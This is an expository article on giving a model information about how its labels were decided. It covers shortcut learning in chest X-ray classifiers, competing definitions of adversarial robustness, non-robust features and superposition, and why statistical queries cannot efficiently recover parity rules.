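# Telling a model how its labels were decided: labeller-provided information, explanation supervision and robustness

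## What does it mean to tell a model how its labels were decided?

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from examples that come with their answers. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "cat". Training adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels. The resulting model is then used to label inputs that were not in the training set.

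The teacher is whatever assigns the labels, and the student is the model that trains on them. The teacher is usually a person, but it can also be another model or a physical process. Ma and Ying (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness Requires An Active Teacher*, use these terms to distinguish the labeller from the source of the inputs. The teacher can label inputs from outside the training data, as when a radiologist reads an X-ray from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training set, but the student may not be able to label them correctly.

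The labelling mechanism is the rule, features or reasons a teacher uses to arrive at a label. Ordinary training sets leave it out. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) describe labels alone as the least supervision one can give for a task, and contrast them with the help a person gets from someone who also explains. Ma and Ying proposed that the teacher should volunteer information about the mechanism, and called such a teacher an "active teacher". In a larger and mostly separate literature on explanation supervision (also called explanation-guided learning), researchers train models on people's reasons as well as their labels. The question for both approaches is when this information changes how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

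In the AI of the 1980s, "explanation-based learning" meant something different from telling a model how its labels were decided. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) and *Explanation-Based Learning* (DeJong and Mooney, 1986) describe a program that starts with a domain theory, which is a stock of rules and facts about its subject. The program uses this theory to prove why a single example belongs to a concept, then keeps the general conditions under which the proof holds.

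### Two rules that fit the same labels

Suppose a model has to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The teacher, a radiologist, looks for cloudy patches in the lung and ignores the small metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to tell left from right. The marker differs between hospitals. Suppose also that the training images come from two hospitals, and that every patient at one has pneumonia and no patient at the other does. A rule based on cloudy patches and a rule based on the marker would then both fit the labels perfectly. No number of additional images from those two hospitals would distinguish the rules, but an image from a third hospital might.

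The same problem occurs in real data, though in a less extreme form. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The model scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the pooled test set. The model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, so a good part of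 the 0.931 probably came from telling the hospitals apart.

To check this, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, with pneumonia always at 5% overall. When both sources had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those sources and 0.732 on Indiana's. When they drew nearly all the pneumonia cases from Mount Sinai (9.9% against 0.1%), the score rose to 0.899 on new images from the same sources and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. The scores changed because the hospital was now a much better predictor of the label and the network used it, even though the number of sick patients was the same.

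Many retellings overstate the role of the metal marker. Zech and colleagues found it by inspecting a different network, which they had trained to identify the hospital. That network was right on more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. They did not show that the pneumonia network used the marker. Even the hospital-identifying network did not need it, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source. An instruction to ignore the marker would therefore have left many other clues to the hospital in the images.

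Software inferred the Mount Sinai labels from radiologists' written reports. It counted an image as positive when the report raised pneumonia as a possibility, which was a looser standard than the other two sources applied. Some of the gap in pneumonia rates may therefore have come from differences in labelling rather than differences between patients.

### Features, shortcuts, attributions and rationales

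A feature is any property of an input that a rule can use, such as the brightness of a pixel, the presence of a word or the shape of an object. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the teacher uses. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists "spurious correlation", "confounder" and "Clever Hans behaviour" among the names for roughly this idea. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums.

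Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The task can be solved in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, because the moons are smaller. The network learned to go by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters placed the objects elsewhere. People expect the network to go by shape, but only the person teaching it has that preference, because nothing in the training pictures favours shape over position.

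A shortcut can come from a real link between a feature and the label, not only from an accident of where the data came from. A chest drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so X-rays that show a drain mostly show a collapsed lung too. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a result by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a network for detecting collapsed lungs scored an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The lower score is a problem because the patients without a drain are the ones who have not yet been treated.

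To find out which features a model relies on, researchers often compute an attribution, a score for each part of the input that estimates how much that part influenced the output. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes several ways to compute these scores, which for images are usually shown as a heat map laid over the picture. In a Covid-19 case study in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, the heat map highlighted the letter "R" that marks the patient's right side in the upper corner of an X-ray. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) applied attribution and related methods to other Covid-19 detectors and found that they relied on the same kind of feature, though they had looked accurate until they were tested on images from new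 hospitals.

A rationale is a person's indication of why an example has its label, given as marked words, a marked image region or a written reason. Explanation supervision commonly pushes the model's attributions towards the teacher's rationales during training.

An attribution can also be judged by its plausibility and its fidelity. Plausibility is how well it agrees with a human rationale, which *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) treats as the overlap between the features a model highlights and the ones people marked. Fidelity is how well it reflects what the output depends on. An attribution can be plausible but not faithful. For example, a heat map may highlight the lung while the prediction depends on which hospital the image came from. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) raises the worry that training on rationales could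 make explanations look better without improving the decisions behind them.

### Two kinds of robustness

A model is robust if it keeps giving the right answer when its inputs change, and whether it counts as robust depends on the kind of change.

A shortcut shift is a change between training and test data that breaks or reverses the link between shortcut and label. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, put a number on that link. In the simplest version, with two equally common labels and a shortcut that takes one of two values, let

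$$\zeta = P(\text{shortcut agrees with the label}).$$

In one of their illustrations, ζ is 0.95 in training and 0.5 in testing, where the shortcut carries no information. Below 0.5, the shortcut favours the wrong label. The standard image example is Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land, so a model that has learned the background fails on a water bird in a forest. This kind of failure can happen without anyone intending it, for example when a model is installed in another hospital.

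An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone picks deliberately to make the student err while the teacher's answer stays the same. Researchers usually formalise it as a small vector δ added to the input x, chosen to make the model's loss (its measure of error) as large as possible within a budget ε:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

Here f is the model, y the label and ℓ the loss. The subscript p determines how we measure the size of the change δ. With p = 2 the budget limits the Euclidean length of δ, while with p = ∞ it limits only the largest change to any single feature. Adversarial training, the common defence, generates such perturbations during training and trains the model on them.

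The two problems overlap. Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial examples as at least partly a result of shortcut learning, because the perturbations alter patterns that predict the label well but people cannot see. Ma and Ying's definition of adversarial robustness covers both problems, because it requires the student to agree with the teacher on every input the teacher can label with certainty.

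Improving a model's adversarial robustness does not guarantee better robustness to natural distribution shifts, and can reduce it. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) analyses a linear model whose inputs contain core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which merely correlate with it. If the model uses only the core features, an attacker can concentrate all of the permitted change on them. If it also uses the spurious features, the attacker has to spread that change across both. Adversarial training therefore increases reliance on spurious features when the change is limited in ℓ2 norm. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every feature by the full permitted amount at once, so the spurious features help the model only if they vary on a larger scale than the core ones, too large for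 the permitted change to disrupt. The paper's image experiments agreed with this analysis, with twenty adversarially trained classifiers relying on backgrounds more than ordinary classifiers did across five benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues found exceptions to the trade-off. Perturbations under the p = ∞ budget can reduce reliance on a shortcut that is only moderately correlated with the label, and the benefit persists at strong correlations if the core feature is easier to learn than the shortcut. Their analysis concerns linear classifiers on synthetic data, so it narrows the trade-off more than it refutes it. A claim that explanations make a model "more robust" is still incomplete without the kind of change the model is robust to.

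### What the teacher can supply

Information about the labelling mechanism comes in several forms, and they ask very different amounts of work from the teacher.

| Form | What the teacher must supply | One example or the whole task? | In the X-ray case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family the rule belongs to | The general type of rule, for instance that it is linear or compares two quantities | Whole task | "The label depends on whether the cloudy area exceeds some size" |
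| Features used | A list of the features that count | Whole task | "Only the lungs matter" |
| Features to ignore | A list of features that do not count, or marks showing where they lie | Whole task if naming them is enough, otherwise one example at a time | "Disregard the side marker" |
| Marked regions or words | A box, outline or highlight over the evidence | One example | An outline around the cloudy patch |
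| Named concepts | A vocabulary of concepts, and the value of each concept in each example | Vocabulary for the whole task, values for one example | "Cloudy patch: yes. Fluid: no" |
| Written reasons | A sentence or more on why the label applies | Usually one example, though one set of reasons can serve the whole task | "Pneumonia, because the lower right lung is cloudy" |

A single statement about the whole task can cover every image in the dataset, but the teacher must know the rule and be able to express it in terms that someone can build into a model. Geirhos and colleagues point out that for complex problems the intended solution is mostly impossible to formalise, which is why people use machine learning for them. Teachers can realistically hope to provide only partial information, such as enough to exclude the marker without fully describing what pneumonia looks like.

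Marking individual examples takes less insight but more labour. The radiologist only has to point to the evidence, but has to do it again for each image, and *From Attribution to Action* (2025) identifies the cost of such annotation as the main limit on methods that depend on it. Marks are also ambiguous, because a line drawn around a cloudy patch shows where the evidence is but not whether the patch's brightness, texture or outline decided the label.

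Written reasons are the loosest form. Hase and Bansal define an explanation as what a person might answer to the question "Why does data point x have label y?" In one of their two invented examples, the task is to say how long a journey between two Ethiopian cities takes, and the explanation gives the road distance and a likely driving speed, which the model may not know. In the other, the task is to pick out people's names from a passage, and the explanation is that not every capitalised word is a name and that "June" is a date here. This second explanation adds little about the world, but it rules out treating every capitalised word as a name, a shortcut that would fit many of the labels.

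## Why can labels alone leave a model fragile?

The usual account of supervised learning starts from one joint distribution over inputs and labels. Ma and Ying separate it into a data generator μ, which is a probability distribution over inputs x, and a teacher T, which labels them. The student S trains on these labelled inputs. The teacher's rule also covers inputs that μ never produces, so no sample from μ, however large, reveals all of it.

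The teacher may also be unsure, so with two classes, A and B, its answer T(x) is A, B or U, for "uncertain". Ω_A, Ω_B and Ω_U are the sets of inputs the teacher labels A, B and U. The teacher can classify most inputs in ordinary datasets, so U is seldom needed there, but an attacker can easily produce an image that nobody can classify. When the teacher is a neural network that outputs a probability of A, Ma and Ying suggest answering A above 0.99, B below 0.01 and U in between.

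An adversarial example is then any input that the teacher classifies with certainty and the student gets wrong:

$$T(x) \in \{A, B\} \quad\text{and}\quad S(x) \neq T(x).$$

This definition involves no original image, no limit on the size of a change and no attacker. A student for which no such input exists has what Ma and Ying call strong adversarial robustness. For K classes C₁, …, C_K the condition is

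$$S(x) = T(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in \bigcup_{k=1}^{K} \Omega_{C_k}.$$

The student may answer in any way where the teacher is uncertain, so it does not have to reproduce the teacher's exact boundary.

### A student that learns the wrong line

Ma and Ying illustrate the definition with inputs of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The teacher uses only x₁. It answers A if x₁ is at least 0.5, B if x₁ is at most −0.5, and U otherwise. The training inputs come from two opposite corners of the square, one where both numbers are at least 0.5 and one where both are at most −0.5.

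The student is a maximum-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the training points of both classes. The closest points of the two corners are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so the boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, midway between them. The student labels a point A when this sum is positive and B when it is negative.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Teacher | Sum | Student | Adversarial example? |
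|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.8) | A | 1.5 | A | No |
| (−0.7, −0.8) | B | −1.5 | B | No |
| (−0.6, 0.9) | B | 0.3 | A | Yes |
| (0.6, −0.9) | A | −0.3 | B | Yes |
| (0.1, −0.4) | U | −0.3 | B | No, because the teacher is uncertain |

The student makes no errors on the training distribution, but it is wrong on one eighth of the area where the teacher is certain. More samples from the same two corners would not move the line. Classifying by similarity to the training data would not help either, since (−0.6, 0.9) is 1.1 from the nearest training input of class A and 1.4 from the nearest of class B. If the student were given the information that only x₁ matters, it could drop x₂, and the same maximum-margin method would put the boundary at x₁ = 0, which agrees with the teacher wherever the teacher is certain.

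Ma and Ying call inputs that differ only in x₂ "imperceptible to the teacher", which is misleading for human teachers. A person can see that a water bird is standing in a forest and still not let the forest affect the label. The example depends on the teacher not using x₂, whether or not the teacher can see it.

### Robustness to a particular attack

Strong robustness requires the right answer everywhere the teacher is certain. Ma and Ying also define a weaker version that depends on an attack 𝒜. The attack takes the data distribution μ and the student S, and returns a family 𝒫 of new input distributions. The student is robust to the attack if, on every distribution ν in that family, it agrees with the teacher with probability above 1 − η, counting only inputs the teacher is certain about:

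$$\inf_{\nu \in \mathcal{P}} \; P_{x \sim \nu}\Big( S(x) = T(x) \;\Big|\; x \in \bigcup_{k} \Omega_{C_k} \Big) > 1 - \eta.$$

One possible attack produces every distribution whose inputs lie within a distance ε of inputs that μ can produce, which is close to the usual setting of small perturbations. Another moves each input a fixed distance along the gradient of the student's output. A third only changes how common existing inputs are, by a factor between c and 1/c, and this includes some shortcut shifts. For example, if the shortcut agrees with the label on 95% of training inputs and 50% of test inputs, inputs where they disagree become ten times as common, so the attack includes this shift when c is 0.1.

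The tolerance η has no effect in the distance-based attack. The attack's family of distributions includes some concentrated on a single input, so one confident error within the allowed distance reduces the probability to zero.

### Why a fixed distance is a different requirement

The usual requirement is that the student withstand every change within a budget ε. This neither implies strong robustness nor follows from it.

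The student with the boundary x₁ + x₂ = 0 is very robust by the distance standard, because its answer on a training input stays the same under any change with a Euclidean length below about 0.71. Yet it has adversarial examples in two corners of the square. A student with the boundary x₁ = 0 would have no adversarial examples, but would tolerate changes only up to 0.5. Judged by distance alone, the student that learned the wrong rule would therefore seem better.

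In Ma and Ying's other case, the teacher's two classes fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters of the plane and meet at the origin. A student whose boundary passes through the origin between them agrees with the teacher everywhere. But the points (−0.001, 0.001) and (0.001, −0.001) belong to different classes and are less than 0.003 apart, and however small a perturbation we allow, some such pair is closer together than that. The student is strongly robust but has no ℓ2 robustness. Such teachers are common, since anyone judging whether a number is positive, or which of two objects is larger, can change their answer after a very small change in the input.

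Distance is also a poor measure of how different two pictures look to people. Ma and Ying compare a picture that looks like a face with two altered versions, one that looks like two fish and a noisy one that still looks like the face. The fish version is 43 units of Euclidean distance from the original, and the noisy version is 89. A distance limit large enough to include the noisy version would also require the student to call the fish a face. Their definition avoids this because it is based on the teacher's answer to the changed input. For the same reason, it never forces a student to give up accuracy on ordinary data.

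### When student and teacher measure similarity differently

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, had already put the labeller, which they call the oracle, into the definition. They split the learner f₁ and the oracle f₂ into two steps each: a function g that extracts features, and a simple rule that turns the features into a label. Each also has its own distance d between inputs, measured on its own features. An adversarial example is an input x′ that the oracle finds very similar to a starting input x and gives the same label, while the learner changes its answer:

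$$f_1(x) \neq f_1(x'), \qquad f_2(x) = f_2(x'), \qquad d_2\big(g_2(x), g_2(x')\big) < \delta_2.$$

The oracle can be a machine instead of a person. In one example, a virtual machine is used to check whether a PDF file is malicious by running it, and the learner is trained to predict the result with less computation.

Their central theorem concerns learners that are continuous almost everywhere, which roughly means that a tiny change in the learner's features almost never changes its answer. Such a learner is robust exactly when any two inputs that are close for the oracle are also close for the learner. They argue that a single unnecessary feature is therefore enough to destroy robustness, however accurate the learner is. They illustrate this with an oracle that uses one feature and a learner that uses two correlated ones, which is nearly the same setup as Ma and Ying's.

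The two theories define success differently. A learner that gives every input the same label never changes its answer, so it is robust by the 2016 definition, as Wang, Gao and Qi acknowledge, but it fails Ma and Ying's because it disagrees with the teacher. Ma and Ying also compare labels directly instead of distances because, they say, the distances are hard to identify in practice.

Because the teacher is uncertain about some inputs, a student may not have to ignore a shortcut completely, as long as it relies on the shortcut little enough. Take a student that answers A when 3x₁ + x₂ is positive and B when it is negative. It uses the unnecessary feature x₂, but it is strongly robust in Ma and Ying's example because when x₁ is at least 0.5, the sum is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the same holds with signs reversed for B. The student gives different answers to (0.1, 0.9) and (0.1, −0.9), which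 are identical for an oracle that uses only x₁, but the teacher is uncertain about both. This robustness depends on x₂ having a limited range. If x₂ could be arbitrarily large, any weight on it would eventually produce an error on an input the teacher is confident about.

### Predictive features that people do not use

In the two-dimensional example, x₂ predicts the label only because the training inputs come from two corners. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary photographs contain features that predict the label on new photographs too, although people do not use them. With labels y of +1 or −1, they call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation δ:

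$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0.$$

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. Ordinary training has no reason to avoid it.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They first trained an ordinary classifier, then altered each training image slightly until that classifier assigned it to a different category, and relabelled the image with that category. To a person, the photographs looked nearly unchanged and had the wrong labels. Finally, they trained a new classifier on the altered set and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test images.

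When they chose the new categories at random, the new classifier was right on 63.3% of the test images, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, they always replaced each category with the same wrong one, so that anything visible in the picture pointed to the wrong answer, and accuracy was still 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applied the method to five biomedical datasets and also found useful non-robust features.

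Ma and Ying fit this result into their framework: the teacher does not use the non-robust features, and the labels give the student no reason to reject them. The problem is worse than in their own example because here the extra features do help on new data from the same source, so giving them up can lower accuracy. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0.7% to 61.6% but lowered it on unaltered images from 94.1% to 87.8%. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that models that are both robust and interpretable will require people to encode human priors explicitly in training, which is close to asking for an active teacher.

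Later work has disputed what these features are. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a model can also generalise after training on unaltered images that are all mislabelled, and argued that the original experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that a new model can learn from those errors only if they carry features that work on real images, which was their original hypothesis.

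In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested robust and non-robust features in self-supervised learning, which trains on images without labels. They scored each kind of feature by dividing the accuracy it supported by the accuracy from unaltered images. In the worst of four training methods on CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. Li and colleagues therefore call the non-robust features shortcuts tied to one way of training. They had extracted the features from models trained with labels, which may have favoured that way of training, but the result still suggests that using labels is part of why models learn non-robust features.

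A teacher may also find it hard to exclude non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of them are entangled with the patterns that robust features respond to, so telling a model to ignore a non-robust feature could also affect the robust ones.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether carefully chosen data alone could pass on the right features. They altered training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained model uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a noticeably more robust classifier, but the effect fades under stronger attacks. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 3/255 of its range, accuracy was 42.2%. At 8/255 it was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Their analysis indicates that the new classifier had returned to using non-robust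 features, because the dataset does not determine how a model processes it. This is good evidence for Ma and Ying's general point, since even data built around the desired features did not make the classifier use them.

### Fragility that has other causes

Ma and Ying go further and attribute adversarial examples in general to missing information about the teacher. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) had already described a case that does not easily fit this explanation. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A neural network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through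 the data, so the labels were sufficient and the fragility came from fitting the wrong ones. A teacher who said that some labels were wrong would also have helped.

Nakkiran also built attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers that carry no useful features. These attacks fooled a freshly trained second network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard attacks. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the finding and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. The share that do seems to depend on the size of the attack. Crawford and colleagues measured how much each successful attack on one network affected four others trained in the same way. With changes of up to 3/255, about 40% of the attacks barely affected the other networks, which suggests a flaw peculiar to the first network. That figure fell to 0.2% with changes of up to 8/255.

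Another possible cause is how networks store features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can combine many of these small effects. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that more superposition made small artificial networks more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, and only through an indirect measure.

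Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks to find which of several classes had the most total evidence. Every input was evidence for some class, so there was no shortcut to remove. But the networks had fewer internal dimensions than classes, so their representations of the classes overlapped, which is called superposition. The networks were more than 95% accurate but still vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and the successful attacks closely matched those predicted from the overlap. A list of the features the teacher uses would not have protected these networks. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as enough to make a network vulnerable, though not the only possible cause, and as a complement to explanations based on the data.

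*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two accounts. In a toy network with 30 robust and 70 non-robust features, adversarial training made the network drop all the non-robust features and keep all the robust ones. However, the robust features were designed to be thirty times stronger, so the attack could easily overwhelm the others. The task was also to reconstruct the input rather than to label it.

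### Does the definition cover too much?

Ma and Ying's definition counts every confident error as adversarial, whether it comes from a hospital's new scanner or from an attacker who alters pixels. Using one term for both hides the fact that a remedy for one kind of error can make the other worse. Still, a broad definition has some support, since Engstrom and colleagues accept that small ℓp perturbations are only a small part of what models should withstand.

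The definition also doesn't count some strange behaviour as an error. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, searched for images that a CIFAR-10 classifier assigns to a category with more than 90% confidence. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for natural photographs of a category, and most looked like noise. The comparison is uneven, because the photographs only approximate the full set of images a person would recognise. Still, if the teacher labels noise "uncertain", a student that confidently calls it a cat has made no error under the definition. Such answers would count as errors if the teacher had a "none of these" class and could assign noise to it with certainty.

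Nobody can measure the teacher's full region of certainty, because it includes images that no one has made. Anyone who could label all of them would not need a student. The region's boundary is also unclear. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people agreed with a machine's labels for adversarial images well above chance, and others in which altered images misled people who saw them only briefly. Whether a teacher is certain, and of which label, may depend on how long they look and which answers they can choose from.

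The best reply is that strong robustness defines a correct student, while the version tied to an attack specifies what to test. An evaluator can choose a change, such as a new hospital or a limit on pixel changes, sample inputs from it and ask the teacher to label them. One confident disagreement shows that a student is not strongly robust, although no number of agreements can prove that it is. Some teachers can label any input. A virtual machine can run any PDF file, and *Understanding Robustness in Teacher-Student Setting* (2021) uses a neural network as the teacher, so that each altered image can be labelled again instead of being assumed to keep its original label. Even with such a teacher, the student has to choose what to ask, and Ma and Ying prove that for some rules, asking about individual features would take impractically many attempts.

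## Can the model get the information by asking, or must it be told?

A student that lacks information about the labelling mechanism could try asking for it. Ma and Ying call the student active and the teacher passive when the student chooses the questions and the teacher only answers them. They argue that this arrangement can fail where an active teacher would succeed, and they support this with two theorems and two small demonstrations.

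### Asking about one feature at a time

Their Theorem 2 concerns a student that asks, in effect, "how far do you use this feature?" The student proposes a feature h, which is any function that gives each input a 0 or a 1. The teacher, whose labels T(x) are also 0 or 1, returns the correlation

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \nu}[\,h(x)\,T(x)\,]$$

to within a tolerance α. This number is the share of inputs that have both the feature and the label 1. The average runs over ν, the distribution that the attack produces, so the answer covers inputs that never occur in training.

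Such a question is a kind of statistical query. Kearns (1998) introduced these queries in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* to study algorithms that learn from averages over many examples without seeing individual examples. Random label errors change these averages predictably, so the algorithms can tolerate such errors.

The teachers in Theorem 2 follow parity rules. An input is a list of d numbers, each 0 or 1. The teacher looks at a subset S of the coordinates and answers 1 if an even number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise:

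$$T(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + (-1)^{\sum_{i \in S} x_i}\Big).$$

The training data contain only two inputs, (0, 0, …, 0) and (1, 0, …, 0). Every teacher in the theorem uses the first coordinate, so they all give these inputs the labels 1 and 0, and the data can't distinguish between the 2^(d−1) possible rules. The attack then draws inputs uniformly from all 2^d possibilities. Ma and Ying prove that no student can reach high accuracy on these inputs for every such teacher if the number of feature queries grows at most polynomially in d and the tolerance shrinks at most polynomially.

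To see why, suppose d = 4 and the teacher uses coordinates 1 and 3, so the label is 1 when x₁ and x₃ are equal.

| Feature the student asks about | Does the teacher use it? | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ is 1 | Yes | 0.25 |
| x₂ is 1 | No | 0.25 |
| x₃ is 1 | Yes | 0.25 |
| x₄ is 1 | No | 0.25 |
| x₁ and x₂ are equal | Only x₁ | 0.25 |
| x₁ and x₃ are equal | Yes, this is the rule | 0.50 |

A question about a single coordinate gets the same answer whether the teacher uses that coordinate or ignores it, so correlation is a poor measure of use here. Only a question about the right combination of coordinates gets a different answer, and there are exponentially many combinations.

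More elaborate features do not help much. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, explains that different parities are uncorrelated when inputs are uniform, so no single feature can correlate noticeably with many of them. For any feature, the teacher can reply with half the feature's frequency, which is within the tolerance α for all but at most 1/(4α²) parities. With a tolerance of 0.01, each question therefore rules out at most 2,500 parities. With 100 coordinates there are about 6 × 10²⁹ candidates, so the student could need more than 10²⁶ questions.

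Parities are an extreme case. Kearns found that statistical queries were enough to learn practically every other class of rules then known to be learnable from labelled examples, including axis-aligned rectangles and, for suitably symmetric data, linear rules. However, the difficulty extends to decision trees, which people do write down. Reyzin lists them among the classes that cannot be learned efficiently from statistical queries, because a tree of moderate size can encode a parity of a few variables.

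### Knowing the type of rule

In Theorem 3 the teacher volunteers that the rule is a parity, and the student can ask for the label of any input it likes. It asks about the input with only zeros, then about each input with a single 1. If the label changes when coordinate i becomes 1, the teacher uses that coordinate. For the teacher that uses coordinates 1 and 3, the student gets these answers:

| Input | Label | What the student learns |
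|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | Label to compare with |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | The teacher uses x₁ |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | The teacher ignores x₂ |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | The teacher uses x₃ |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | The teacher ignores x₄ |

Five answers determine the labels of all 16 inputs, and in general d + 1 are enough. The student is then strongly robust, meaning that it agrees with the teacher wherever the teacher is certain. The training data already contained the first two answers, so the student needs only d − 1 new ones.

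### What the two theorems compare

Ma and Ying present the theorems as evidence that an active teacher may be necessary. But the student in Theorem 3 has two advantages over the student in Theorem 2. It knows that the rule is a parity, and it can ask a different kind of question.

Knowing that the rule is a parity would not have helped the student in Theorem 2. Kearns proved that no algorithm can learn every parity efficiently from statistical queries, even one designed only for parities. In the proof, the unknown rule is a randomly chosen parity, and the answer to any query hardly depends on which one it is (the variance is at most 1/2^(d+2)). The gain in Theorem 3 therefore requires labelled queries as well as this knowledge.

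Labelled queries alone are not enough either. In the d = 4 example, a student that knows nothing about the type of rule would still have 11 unlabelled inputs after the five answers, and 2¹¹ = 2,048 rules would fit those answers. In general, if any labelling is possible, the student can only guess on inputs it has not asked about. To be sure of an error rate of at most ε on uniform inputs, it must ask about at least (1 − 2ε)2^d of them, which is 90% of all inputs for an error rate of 5%.

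| What the student knows | Questions needed if it asks about correlations | Questions needed if it asks for labels |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is a parity | Exponentially many | At most d + 1 |
| Nothing about the type of rule | Exponentially many | Most of the 2^d inputs |

The fair test of the teacher's information is to let both students ask for labels. Knowing the family then reduces the number of questions needed from most of 2^d to d + 1, which supports Ma and Ying's conclusion better than their two theorems do. But this doesn't show that being told the family can replace asking for labels. The student in Theorem 3 relies on both, since Ma and Ying give labelling extra inputs as an example of how a passive teacher answers an active student.

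Kearns notes that a learner can identify a parity from random labelled examples, without choosing its inputs, by solving linear equations modulo 2. In the case with d = 4, the label 0 for (1, 1, 0, 1) means that the teacher uses an odd number of the coordinates 1, 2 and 4. With 100 coordinates, a few more than 100 random examples from ν will usually determine the rule. By contrast, a teacher estimating a single correlation to within 0.01 by sampling would have to label thousands of inputs, and the learner could not work out the rule from the average of those labels, though it could from the labels themselves.

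If some labels are wrong at random, the equations contradict one another, and Reyzin reports that the problem is then widely believed to have no efficient solution. The algorithm in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2000) takes only slightly less than exponential time. A student that can choose its inputs avoids this difficulty by asking about many pairs of inputs that differ in one coordinate and checking whether the two labels differ in most of the pairs.

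A student might also discover the family without a teacher's help. *Biased Linearity Testing in the 1% Regime* (2025) describes a test by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld in which the student picks two random inputs, adds them coordinate by coordinate modulo 2, and asks for the labels of both inputs and their sum. If the rule is a parity of the kind used here, an even number of the three labels will be 0. According to *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024), about 1/ε repetitions will detect any rule that differs from every parity on at least a share ε of inputs, however many coordinates there are. But the student has to think of parities before it can test for them, and passing the test only shows that the rule is close to a parity, which is not enough for strong robustness.

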